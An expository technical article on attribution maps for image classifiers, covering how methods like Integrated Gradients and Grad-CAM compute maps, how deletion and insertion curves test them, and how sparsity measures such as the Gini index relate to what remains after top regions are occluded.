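# Sparse attribution maps and what is left after the top features are occluded

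## Attribution maps, occlusion and deletion curves

An attribution map is a set of scores that measure how much each part of a model's input contributed to a particular output. The best-known examples explain image classifiers, which take in the pixels of an image and return a score for each possible class. Researchers usually draw the map as a colour overlay on the image, with red for high scores, and also call it a saliency map or heatmap. It can help explain why a classifier made a mistake. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a map for a network that had reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the high scores were on the one black sheep.

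In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) define an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input and a class and returns one number per input feature. These numbers form the map, so the same photograph has one map for "dog" and another for "ball".

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog on a lawn a score of 0.90 for "dog". We divide the photograph into ten regions, in two rows of five, and define a region's attribution as the sum of its pixels' attribution scores. The head gets 0.50, the chest 0.25, the front paws 0.05, the back 0.04, the hind legs 0.03, the tail 0.02, and a ball 0.01, while the three regions of grass each get 0. Two of the ten regions, the head and chest, account for five-sixths of the total, so the map is sparse.

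### How the main methods compute a map

The cheapest maps come from the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly. A gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the picture, and the score may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example that climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the whole reason for the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input *x*′, an "empty" input such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

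$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here *g*ᵢ(*t*) is the gradient for pixel *i* at a fraction *t* of the way from the reference input to the real one. A pixel's attribution *a*ᵢ is therefore the change in its value between the two inputs, multiplied by its average gradient along the path.

Class activation maps are built from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, which produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid shows where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid by the gradient of the class score, averaged over that grid, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative sums to zero. For the VGG network the result has only 14 × 14 cells, so stretching it over the photograph gives a coarse map in which neighbouring pixels have similar scores.

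Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the whole class score among the input pixels. It starts at the output and passes each neuron's share back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. A negative share marks a pixel as evidence against the class. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) applied the method to a handwritten 3 to find the evidence that it was a 9. The gap where a 9 would close its loop counted as evidence against a 9.

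Perturbation methods need no access to the network's interior. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the picture and measured the drop in the class score at each position. That drop is the attribution of the patch under the square. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, covers many places at once with random masks, and a pixel's attribution is the average class score over the masks that leave it visible. RISE makes the masks by smoothly enlarging small grids, so the maps are also smooth.

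A related family of methods uses optimisation to find a single mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for a small region whose removal suppresses the class score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the method as replacing the region with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version, and penalising large or ragged masks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the mask's area in advance instead of balancing penalties, then finds the smooth mask of that area that keeps the model's output highest. The deletion version finds the mask whose removal lowers the output most.

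### Completeness

A map is complete when its scores add up to the change in the model's output between the reference input and the actual input:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the black reference image scores 0.00 for "dog", the ten attributions in the example must add up to 0.90, and they do. Integrated Gradients has this property, called completeness, because the gradients along the path, each multiplied by the distance travelled, sum to the total increase in the score. Relevance propagation has it because no layer creates or destroys relevance, but its attributions sum to *f*(*x*) itself, with an output of zero as the neutral state. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, tabulate more than twenty methods against properties of this kind. In their table, plain gradients, Grad-CAM, sliding occlusion, RISE and optimised masks lack completeness.

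An example from the same survey shows how much attributions can depend on the reference input. Suppose the model multiplies two features, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, and both equal 1. With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With the reference (1, 0), the first feature never changes along the path, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both maps are complete, because their attributions sum to the change in output, which is 1. Occluding one feature at a time with zero gives each feature an attribution of 1, because the output falls from 1 to 0 in either case. These attributions sum to 2, twice the change in output.

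### Building a deletion curve

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a large network, so researchers test maps by their consequences. They want a map to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually uses. If the regions with the highest attribution matter, removing them should lower the model's score quickly.

Occlusion removes a region of an image by replacing its pixels with a fill value so that the model cannot use them. The fill value may be black, the mean colour, blur, noise or newly generated content. It is easy to confuse with the reference input, since both are often black, but the reference input is the starting point from which a method such as Integrated Gradients measures contributions. The two can differ, so a researcher can compute a map against a black reference and then test it with grey squares.

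For the dog, the test begins by ranking the ten regions from the highest attribution to the lowest, breaking ties by some fixed rule. The order then stays as it is. The classifier scores the intact photograph, then the photograph with the head blacked out, then with the head and chest blacked out, and so on until the whole picture is black. The scores might run like this:

| Regions occluded | Newly occluded region | Its attribution | Score for "dog" |
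|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 0.90 |
| 1 | head | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | chest | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | front paws | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 4 | back | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 5 | hind legs | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 6 | tail | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 7 | ball | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 8 | grass | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 9 | grass | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | grass | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The deletion curve plots the last column against the fraction of the picture occluded. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives the deletion AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.29 here. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced the metric under this name, treat a sharp drop, and hence a low area, as the sign of a good explanation. Most later work does the same.

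Methods for computing deletion curves vary. In an earlier procedure, Samek and colleagues replaced windows of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, stopped after 100 windows, or 15.7% of the image, and measured the area above the curve, so a larger number is better. Gevaert and colleagues also stop at about 15%, arguing that a heavily masked image no longer resembles the data, and they record the classifier's output before it is converted into a probability. Others record accuracy over a whole test set. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), which explains a classifier of time series, ranks the patches of each series once, replaces the top *r* of them and counts how many series the model still classifies correctly. Its algorithm has a separate setting for the replacement rule, with three options. This is a sensible precaution, since *Back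 to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to the fill value.

### Insertion, and the reverse order

The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred picture and puts the regions back, highest attribution first. A good map should make the score rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a heavily blurred photograph, because pixels pasted onto a plain canvas form sharp outlines that can suggest an object. In their example, an oval patch may pass for a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

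Another version of the test occludes the regions of lowest attribution first. The score should then stay high for as long as possible, so a large area under the curve is again good. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses this order and replaces up to 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports both orders, calling the perturbation "positive" when the most-attributed regions are removed first and "negative" when the least-attributed are. Whether a low "deletion score" is good therefore depends on which regions were removed first.

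With the same fill value, the curve for least-relevant-first occlusion is the insertion curve read backwards, because putting the top three regions of the dog onto a black canvas produces the same picture as blacking out the other seven. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use this to derive that the insertion and deletion areas add to one. However, their formulas define the deletion curve as the change in the output when the least important features are removed first. The usual deletion curve is measured by removing the most important features first, which produces different pictures, so the insertion area does not determine its area.

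### What "little is left" can mean

Many maps, like the dog's, have most of their score in a few places. Samek and colleagues consider this a merit and want heatmaps to be "as sparse and non-random as possible". The Gini index, for instance, measures this concentration. It is 0 when all regions score equally and close to 1 when a single region has the whole score. Covering the top regions of a sparse map seems to leave little behind. The sparseness alone might explain this, or the model might really depend on a few regions. The explanation method might also concentrate its scores more than the model warrants, or the black squares might do damage of their own. "Little" can refer to any of three quantities, and we can't explain the effect until we know which one is meant.

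One is the remaining attribution, the share of the original map's total that lies outside the top *k* regions:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

The absolute values keep negative scores from cancelling positive ones. For the dog, with head and chest covered, the remaining attribution is 0.15 out of 0.90, or 17%. This percentage is calculated from the finished map without running the model again, so it can't be used to check whether the map is correct.

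Another is the recomputed map, made by applying the same method to the picture with the head and chest blacked out. If the method is complete, the new map must add up to 0.60, the new score minus the reference score. Under Integrated Gradients with a black reference, the blacked-out pixels equal the reference and receive zero, so the eight uncovered regions, which shared 0.15 in the original map, now share 0.60. With a grey fill and a black reference, the covered squares could also receive some of the attribution. If a method is not complete, the total need not follow the score. A picture of the map may also hide how strong the attributions are. When Selvaraju and colleagues turn Grad-CAM maps into bounding boxes, they keep every pixel above 15% of the map's own maximum, so pixels in a faint map can pass as easily as those in a strong one.

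The third quantity is the model's score on the occluded picture, which the deletion curve plots. For the dog, this score is 0.60, two-thirds of the original, when only a sixth of the attribution remains.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." A map may put nearly all its weight on "great". Masking that word leaves little attribution, but "liked" is still enough to identify the review as positive, and a recomputed map could move its weight there. For this reason, the paper's test recomputes the importance scores after every round of masking. It also retrains the model each time, so each new map explains a new model, whereas a deletion curve keeps the model fixed.

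Some experiments record more than one of these quantities. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) covers the mouth, one eye or both eyes of a face with skin colour, and gives a new heatmap and happiness score for each version.

The original map can also overstate what is left after occlusion. In the model that multiplies two features, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives each feature an attribution of one half, the least sparse map possible for two features. Setting one feature to zero leaves half of the original attribution, but the model's output and every entry of the recomputed map become 0.

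## How sparseness is measured and how much attribution remains

We can calculate the remaining attribution from a finished map alone, so it is worth finding out how much of the effect is plain arithmetic before bringing in the model. Take a new map with ten regions of equal size, scaled so that the scores add up to 1:

0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0

The top three regions hold 0.87 of the attribution, so covering them leaves 13%.

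### Measures of sparseness

The share held by the top *k* regions is the simplest measure of sparseness. It is 1 minus the remaining attribution *R*ₖ, and its drawback is that somebody has to choose *k*. The Gini index summarises the whole map in one number. Economists devised it to measure inequality of wealth, and a sparse map is an unequal one. To compute it, divide each region's absolute score by the total to get its share *p*, number the *N* regions from the largest share to the smallest, and apply

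$$G = 1 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j\left(j-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For the map above, the sum is 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.12 × 2.5 + … = 1.52, so the Gini index is 1 − 0.2 × 1.52 = 0.696. A map with all its attribution in one region has a Gini index of 1 − 1/*N*, which is 0.9 for ten regions and almost 1 for a map of many thousands of pixels.

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide it by its largest possible value:

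$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

*H* is 1 when all regions have equal shares of the attribution and 0 when one region has all of it, so here a low value means a sparse map. Our map has *H* = 0.60. Researchers often classify *H* as a measure of "complexity" because they consider an explanation that points to fewer features simpler.

The maximum-to-mean ratio comes from Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. It is the highest score divided by the average score, which is 0.50 / 0.10 = 5 for our map. They measured ratios of 5.28 for Grad-CAM and 8.54 for the related method Ablation-CAM, using the same ResNet50 network on photographs of birds. A ratio of 5.28 means the average score is 19% of the highest.

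Some researchers measure sparseness by counting the features whose importance exceeds a threshold. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) report this count alongside the Gini index in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, a study of explanations for language models. With a threshold of 0.05, the count for our map is four. If we first rescale the map so that its highest score is 1, the same threshold gives five, although the features' relative scores are unchanged.

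Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six properties that a sparseness measure should have. Multiplying every score by the same factor or duplicating the whole set of scores should not change sparseness. Moving part of a large score to a smaller one, provided the larger one stays larger, or adding a constant to every score should lower it. Adding more scores of zero or increasing an already dominant score should raise it. Only the Gini index had all six properties. The Shannon entropy measures they tested had none, but those use different formulas from *H* above, which does not change when every score is multiplied by the same factor.

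None of these measures depends on where the attribution is. Myana and colleagues point out that scrambling a map's pixels changes neither its entropy nor its Gini index. A high Gini index also doesn't prove that an explanation is good. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations for aerial and satellite images, warns that the index penalises an accurate map when the evidence is spread evenly over the scene, so a compact but misleading map can score better.

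### Remaining attribution and the Lorenz curve

The Gini index has a graphical interpretation that relates it directly to occlusion. With regions ordered from the smallest share to the largest, a Lorenz curve plots the running total of their shares against the fraction of regions counted. The curve is a straight diagonal for an even map, but for a sparse map it stays close to zero and climbs steeply at the end. Hurley and Rickard describe the Gini index as twice the area between the diagonal and this curve.

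In our map, the seven smallest regions hold 0.13 of the attribution. They are also the seven regions that remain visible when we cover the top three. In general, covering the top *k* regions leaves the *N* − *k* smallest, so if *L*(*u*) is the height of the Lorenz curve at the fraction *u*,

$$R_k = L\!\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

The curve of remaining attribution is the Lorenz curve reversed. As we cover zero to ten regions, the remaining fraction is 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.07, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0, 0. Reversing a curve doesn't change the area under it, and the area under the Lorenz curve is half of 1 − *G*. Joining the eleven points with straight lines therefore gives an area of (1 − 0.696)/2 = 0.152. This means that, on average, a unit of attribution disappears when we have covered about 15% of the picture.

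This argument doesn't depend on the model. If we shuffled the ten scores at random over the photograph, covering the three highest would still leave 13% of the attribution. The same would be true of a randomly generated map whose scores were just as unequal. For a fixed map, then, sparseness alone explains why little attribution is left.

### Maps with the same Gini index

A single index does not determine how much attribution remains after a given number of regions are occluded. For example, a map with 0.60 of its attribution in one region and the rest spread evenly over the other nine has a Gini index of exactly 0.5, and so does a map with 0.20 in each of five regions and nothing in the other five. The table compares these two maps with the worked example and an even map.

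| Map | Gini index | Entropy *H* | Maximum / mean | Left after 1 region | Left after 3 | Left after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.70 | 0.60 | 5 | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| One peak of 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 6 | 40% | 31% | 22% |
| Five equal regions | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2 | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Even | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% |

Covering one region leaves 40% of the attribution in the map with one peak and 80% in the map with five equal regions, but covering five regions leaves 22% in the first map and none in the second. The map with one peak is the sparsest by the maximum-to-mean ratio, while the worked example is the sparsest by the Gini index and the entropy.

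These two maps are the extremes for ten regions and a Gini index of 0.5: the top region of such a map holds at least 20% and at most 60%. The upper limit is easy to generalise. If we fix the share held by the top *k* regions, the Gini index is lowest when the attribution is even among those *k* regions and even among the others, and it then equals the top-*k* share minus *k*/*N*. It follows that

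$$R_k \ge 1 - G - \frac{k}{N}$$

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) measured the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps for four networks on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The averages ranged from 0.60 for DenseNet121 to 0.81 for ResNet101. The limit above means that covering the top tenth of a map's entries must leave, on average, at least 30% of the attribution for DenseNet121 and at least 9% for ResNet101. An Integrated Gradients map can therefore look like a few bright spots and still have much of its attribution in a faint background. The paper's own method, also called H-Sets, scores groups of interacting pixels together and reached 0.94 to 0.98. At those values the limit is below zero, so covering the top tenth could remove all the attribution.

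### When the deletion curve follows the map

So far nothing connects the remaining attribution to the model's score. The two are the same in one ideal case, and deriving that case shows which assumptions are needed to infer a map's sparseness from a deletion curve.

Suppose the model is additive, meaning that its score is a constant plus a separate term for each region:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

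Let *c*ᵢ be the contribution of region *i*, the amount by which its term changes between the reference input *x*′ and the actual picture: *c*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *f*ᵢ(*x*′ᵢ). If we fill the top *k* regions with the corresponding parts of the reference input, their contributions vanish and the others stay as they were. The score of the occluded picture *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is then

$$f(x^{(k)}) = f(x') + \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} c_i$$

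Now normalise the deletion curve so that it runs from 1 for the intact picture to 0 for the fully occluded one:

$$\frac{f(x^{(k)})-f(x')}{f(x)-f(x')} = \frac{\sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

If no contribution is negative and the map's scores equal the contributions, the right-hand side is *R*ₖ. The deletion curve is then the curve of remaining attribution, and we already know the area under that:

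$$\text{deletion AUC} = \frac{1-G}{2}$$

For the worked example this is 0.152, against 0.5 for an even map.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, give a general formula for the area in the additive case. With straight lines between the points and the normalisation above, their formula reduces to the same result. They also show that ranking the regions by contribution is the best order for an additive model. For their comparisons they prefer the area between the deletion curve and a straight line joining its two ends. In the ideal case this area is half the Gini index, or 0.348 for our map. For an additive model, a random order gives an area of zero on average, so the Gini index is twice the improvement over a random order.

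One of their examples is a photograph of an albatross with a deletion AUC of 0.27, which they interpret as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognizing the bird. That interpretation fits a curve that stays high and then drops all at once, but the AUC alone doesn't show whether the curve has that shape. If the classifier were additive and the other assumptions held, the same AUC would come from a gradual decline and would correspond to contributions with a Gini index of 0.46.

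The dog from the previous section shows how far a curve can be from the ideal. Its map has a Gini index of 0.73, which predicts a normalised deletion AUC of 0.13. The actual curve has an area of 0.29, or 0.32 after dividing by the intact score of 0.90. At least one assumption must be false for the dog, and there are five that could be:

1. The model is additive. Interactions between regions break this, and so can the final conversion of scores into probabilities. Suppose a raw score is additive and falls from 5 for the intact picture to −5 for the blank one, and a logistic function turns it into a probability. When 13% of the attribution is left, the probability is only about 2%.

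2. No contribution is negative. With contributions of 1.2 and −0.2, covering the positive region takes the normalised score from 1 to −0.2, and covering the negative one brings it back up to 0. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) notes that a normalised area need not lie between 0 and 1, because a score during deletion can exceed the intact score.

3. The map's scores equal the contributions, or are proportional to them. Integrated Gradients satisfies this for any additive model, but other methods may not. If we square every score in the worked example, its Gini index rises to 0.83 and the formula predicts an area of 0.083. The real area stays at 0.152, since the deletion curve uses only the ranks.

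4. The fill value equals the reference input. Sarpong and Commey caution that deletion curves depend on the replacement value. A black reference, for example, gives a black patch of the picture no attribution under Integrated Gradients, yet covering that patch with grey may change the score.

5. The curve and the map use the same regions, and the curve runs to the end with its final score set to zero. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* divides the scores by the intact score without subtracting the score of the blank picture. If the blank picture scores a tenth as much as the intact one, the ideal area for our map becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.152, or 0.24.

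In this ideal case, a sparser map has a lower deletion AUC only because the model's contributions are more concentrated and the map matches them. If we make the map sparser without changing the model, the formula no longer applies.

Some researchers use this comparison as a test. Magnitude Aligned Scoring compares the model's curve with the fraction of attribution that remains, and a map scores poorly if its attribution is much more or less concentrated than the model's response. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients and reports that its clearest gains are on this score, while it is only competitive on the usual areas. A gap between the two curves means that at least one item in the list has failed, but we can't tell from it which one. In the dog example, if the map came from Integrated Gradients with a black reference, the black squares match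 that reference, so the gap means the model cannot be additive.

### How processing changes the measured sparseness

The numbers above are for a clean list of non-negative scores. Real maps have negative scores, several colour channels and tens of thousands of pixels, and how researchers clean them up can change the Gini index more than switching explanation methods would.

The most basic problem is how to treat negative scores. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) specifies that the Gini index uses absolute values. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula without absolute values in the sorted terms, which can produce invalid results if applied literally to signed scores. For example, two regions with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 are equally strong, so their Gini index should be 0. The literal formula gives 1.5, which is outside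 the index's range.

Many methods and plotting routines set negative scores to zero. To see the effect, make every second score in the worked example negative:

0.50, −0.25, 0.12, −0.06, 0.03, −0.02, 0.01, −0.01, 0, 0

With absolute values, the Gini index is still 0.70, and the top region holds half of the total. After clipping, four regions have scores above zero, the index is 0.84, and the top region holds 76%. Clipping can also lower the index. If the strongest region is evidence against the class and the others are weakly positive, clipping sets the strongest region's score to zero and leaves a nearly even map.

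Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score from every region and divides by the range, so that the map runs from 0 to 1. Gomez and colleagues do this before computing their ratio because different methods produce scores in very different ranges. The division doesn't change sparseness, but subtracting a positive minimum raises it, just as adding a constant lowers it. In the map with one peak of 0.60, the nine weaker regions all drop to zero. The maximum-to-mean ratio rises from 6 to 10, the Gini index rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the share of attribution left after covering the peak falls from 40% to 0%. An even map has a range of zero, so its ratio is undefined after scaling.

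The same min-max scaling can make a sparse signed map look diffuse. If one of the two zeros in the worked example is changed to −0.25, the Gini index of the absolute values is 0.62. Scaling moves the −0.25 to zero and raises every other region, so the region with no attribution ends up at a third of the maximum and the index falls to 0.28.

Myana and colleagues compare six explanation methods on six networks. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet101, they report a normalised entropy of 0.998 and a Gini index of 0.70. These values cannot describe the same scores, because at typical image sizes, scores even enough for that entropy would have a Gini index of roughly 0.2 at most. The mismatch arises because they compute the entropy on a greyscale picture of the map and the Gini index on a separate visualisation. The methods also rank differently on the two measures. Their own method has the sparsest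 maps on all six networks by entropy, but IDGI, an earlier variant of Integrated Gradients, ranks first on five by the Gini index. They attribute this to the maps, saying that IDGI produces a few extremely high pixels over a busy background, while their method produces a quiet background without such peaks. That may well be true, but with two different renderings it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

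The papers also differ in how they handle colour channels. Martino and Tschiatschek take the Gini index over the absolute values of the colour-channel entries, so each pixel contributes three values. Myana and colleagues sum each pixel's channels first. A pixel with channel scores of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 adds 0.6 to the total absolute attribution if we keep the channels separate, and nothing if we sum them.

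Resolution affects some of the measures but not others. If each region of the worked example is divided into 5,000 pixels with equal scores, the picture looks the same, and the Gini index and the maximum-to-mean ratio stay at 0.70 and 5. But the normalised entropy rises from 0.60 to 0.92, which most readers would take for a diffuse map. An entropy from a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM grid is therefore not comparable with one from a full-size pixel map. A count above a fixed threshold is even more sensitive to resolution. If each region's score is shared out among its pixels, none of them reaches 0.05 and the count falls to zero.

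In real pixel maps, attribution varies within a region, and this affects the Gini index. Suppose only half of the pixels in each region carry its attribution, in equal amounts. The index is then 0.85 for the pixels but still 0.70 for the regions, because summing over a region removes the differences inside it. Positive and negative pixels in the same region may also cancel, which can raise or lower the regional index. Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, build occlusion maps from patches of several sizes and measure their concentration at a range of spatial scales, so a reader can check whether a difference holds at more than one resolution. When the index is compared with a deletion curve, the deletion test determines the scale. If the test covers ten regions one at a time, the relevant Gini index is that of the ten regional scores, and using the pixel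 index instead would lead to a prediction of too steep a fall.

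## What a deletion curve can see in a sparse map

In the ideal case above, a sparse map has a steep deletion curve because its scores equal the model's contributions. But the deletion test uses the scores only to sort the regions.

### The order of the scores decides the curve

Changing a map's scores without changing the order in which they rank the regions does not affect its deletion or insertion curves. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph of a bird and a map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. They multiplied every score by a coefficient and applied a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. A larger coefficient concentrates the map around its peak. The four maps they show look very different and have different maximum-to-mean ratios, but they have the same deletion score and the same insertion score.

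We repeat the exercise with the ten-region map from the previous section (0.50, 0.25, 0.12 and so on). Suppose the model is additive and its contributions equal the original scores. The deletion AUC is then 0.152. The last row of the table replaces each score with its rank, from 10 for the highest to 1 for the lowest.

| Version of the map | Gini index | Left after 1 region | Left after 3 | Deletion AUC |
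|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 50% | 13% | 0.152 |
| Softmax, coefficient 1 | 0.08 | 85% | 64% | 0.152 |
| Softmax, coefficient 5 | 0.49 | 52% | 31% | 0.152 |
| Softmax, coefficient 20 | 0.90 | 1% | 0% | 0.152 |
| Ranks | 0.30 | 82% | 51% | 0.152 |

Making a map look sparser without reordering it cannot steepen its deletion curve. In this table, the attribution remaining after three regions are occluded ranges from 64% to almost nothing, but the model's scores on the occluded pictures do not change.

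If two maps of the same photograph have different deletion curves under the same procedure, they must rank the regions differently. So when a sparser method gets a lower deletion AUC in a benchmark, the improvement comes from its ranking. Sparser methods do not always get a lower deletion AUC. Of the six methods that Gomez and colleagues applied to one ResNet50 network, Ablation-CAM had the sparsest maps, measured by maximum-to-mean ratio, but Grad-CAM++ had the lowest deletion AUC (0.016, against 0.022 for Ablation-CAM). Score-CAM's maps were less sparse than those of RISE (5.96 against 6.63), yet its deletion AUC was lower (0.021 against 0.028).

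Some common operations do change the order. Taking absolute values moves strong evidence against the class from the bottom of the list to near the top. Sharpening pixel scores can also change the order when the test removes whole regions. Suppose one region has pixel scores of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and another has four scores of 0.3. The second region has the higher total, 1.2 against 0.9. Squaring every score keeps the pixels in order, but the totals become 0.81 for the first region and 0.36 for the second, so the first now ranks higher.

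Rounding is another exception. If we store the coefficient-20 map as an ordinary 8-bit image, with 255 for the brightest region, the second region gets 2 and the other eight all get 0, so we lose their order.

### Ties and arbitrary tails

Exact zeros are common in attribution maps, partly because many methods set negative scores to zero. The map doesn't rank these zero-scoring features against each other, but the deletion test has to remove them in some order, which the sorting routine usually determines.

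Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into a 10 × 10 grid. A map gives non-zero attributions to eight cells on the head and exactly zero to the other 92. The model scores the intact picture 0.90, and covering the eight cells lowers the score steadily to 0.60. The remaining 0.60 comes equally from the 20 cells in the bottom two rows, which show the dog's body and which the map missed. The other 72 cells are background and contribute nothing.

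The same map, model and photograph can give different deletion AUCs depending on the order in which tied cells are removed. Suppose the sorting routine keeps tied cells in reading order. After removing the head, the test removes the background from the top down, and the score stays at 0.60 until 80 cells are black. The AUC is 0.55. If the program instead sorts the cells from lowest to highest and reverses the list, which is an equally natural way to write it, the tied cells are removed from the bottom up. The score then reaches zero after 28 cells, and the AUC is 0.12. Shuffling the ties gives an average AUC of 0.34.

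Only ten of the 101 points on this curve, those for zero to eight covered cells and the last one, are independent of the tie rule. The height at which the tail begins is still informative, because a score of 0.60 with no attribution left means the map omits most of the evidence. Beyond that point, the shape of the curve depends on the tie rule and the layout of the photograph, not on the map's ranking.

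A simple safeguard is to end the curve at the last non-zero feature, or to repeat the test with several random tie-breaks and report the spread. Stopping at 15% of the picture, roughly as Samek and colleagues do, also helps. Seven of the 15 removed cells would still be tied, but the area up to that point could vary only between 0.095 and 0.102.

Arbitrary tails also appear in published curves. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShearletX, which breaks a picture down into shearlets, elongated edge-like patterns of many sizes and directions, and selects a small set that is enough to preserve the classification. The result is close to a yes-or-no mask, so the unselected shearlets have no order. In curves averaged over 50 photographs for each of three networks, the deletion curve for ShearletX fell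 quickly and then slowed down. The researchers attribute the slow part to the missing order. The insertion curve rose faster than those of the competing methods, peaked and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the shearlets added after the peak, which had probably all been marked as zero and were added in arbitrary order.

Without that explanation, a reader could easily conclude from one curve's slow tail that the classifier had a lot of spare evidence, and from the other's collapse that the unselected parts counted against the class. Either could be true, but neither curve can establish it, because the deletion order is arbitrary.

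Kolek and colleagues also tried ranking pixels by their magnitude in the finished explanation. This test required a less sparse explanation, because too many pixels in a very sparse one can't be ranked, so they lowered the two sparsity penalties from 1 and 2 to 0.5 each. ShearletX then had the best insertion curves on two of the three networks, while its deletion curves were competitive but not the best.

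In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) incidentally measured the effect of ties. They trained a network to tell the time of day from a photograph of a plant, then compared two maps that should differ only by a positive factor for each photograph. Setting negative scores to zero left between 6% and 50% of the pixels at exactly zero. They blacked out the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the pixels and recorded how far the predicted time moved. The averages over 100 photographs differed only at 80% (2.997 and 2.972 hours) and 90% (4.382 and 4.298 hours), the steps at which a test is most likely to have run out of non-zero pixels.

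The difference is 2% at most, much smaller than in the 100-cell example. However, the two maps were numerically almost identical, so their tied pixels may have been sorted in similar orders. Two programs that break ties in opposite orders could differ by more. Rounding also swapped two to six nearly tied pixels at the steps from 20% to 70%, but this didn't affect the reported averages.

Ties don't affect the curve when the tied features already equal the fill value. The plant photographs had their backgrounds removed, which left about 90% of the pixels black. Integrated Gradients with a black reference input gives all of these pixels zero attribution, and blacking them out changes nothing, so their order doesn't matter. The problem here is at the start of the curve. If a map ranks the non-black pixels first, the first 10% step removes nearly all of them, so all such maps get almost the same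 result, however they order those pixels.

### Scores that use the size of the attributions

The area under the curve doesn't reflect the magnitudes of the attribution scores, so some researchers have added measures that do. Gomez and colleagues call a map calibrated if the ratio between any two scores equals the ratio between their effects on the class score. They test this with the deletion correlation, which is the linear correlation between the drop in the class score at each deletion step and the attribution of the area just removed. Their insertion correlation does the same with the rises in the class score as areas are restored to a blurred picture.

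For the six methods on ResNet50, the deletion correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.57, with RISE the highest. The insertion correlations were all slightly negative, between −0.12 and −0.04, so attribution sizes predicted the rises no better than random numbers would. Gomez and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are bad, since none was designed for calibration. The deletion correlation also warrants caution because, with deletion areas of 0.02 to 0.04, nearly all of the drop happens in the first few steps, which makes the correlation depend heavily on a handful of image regions.

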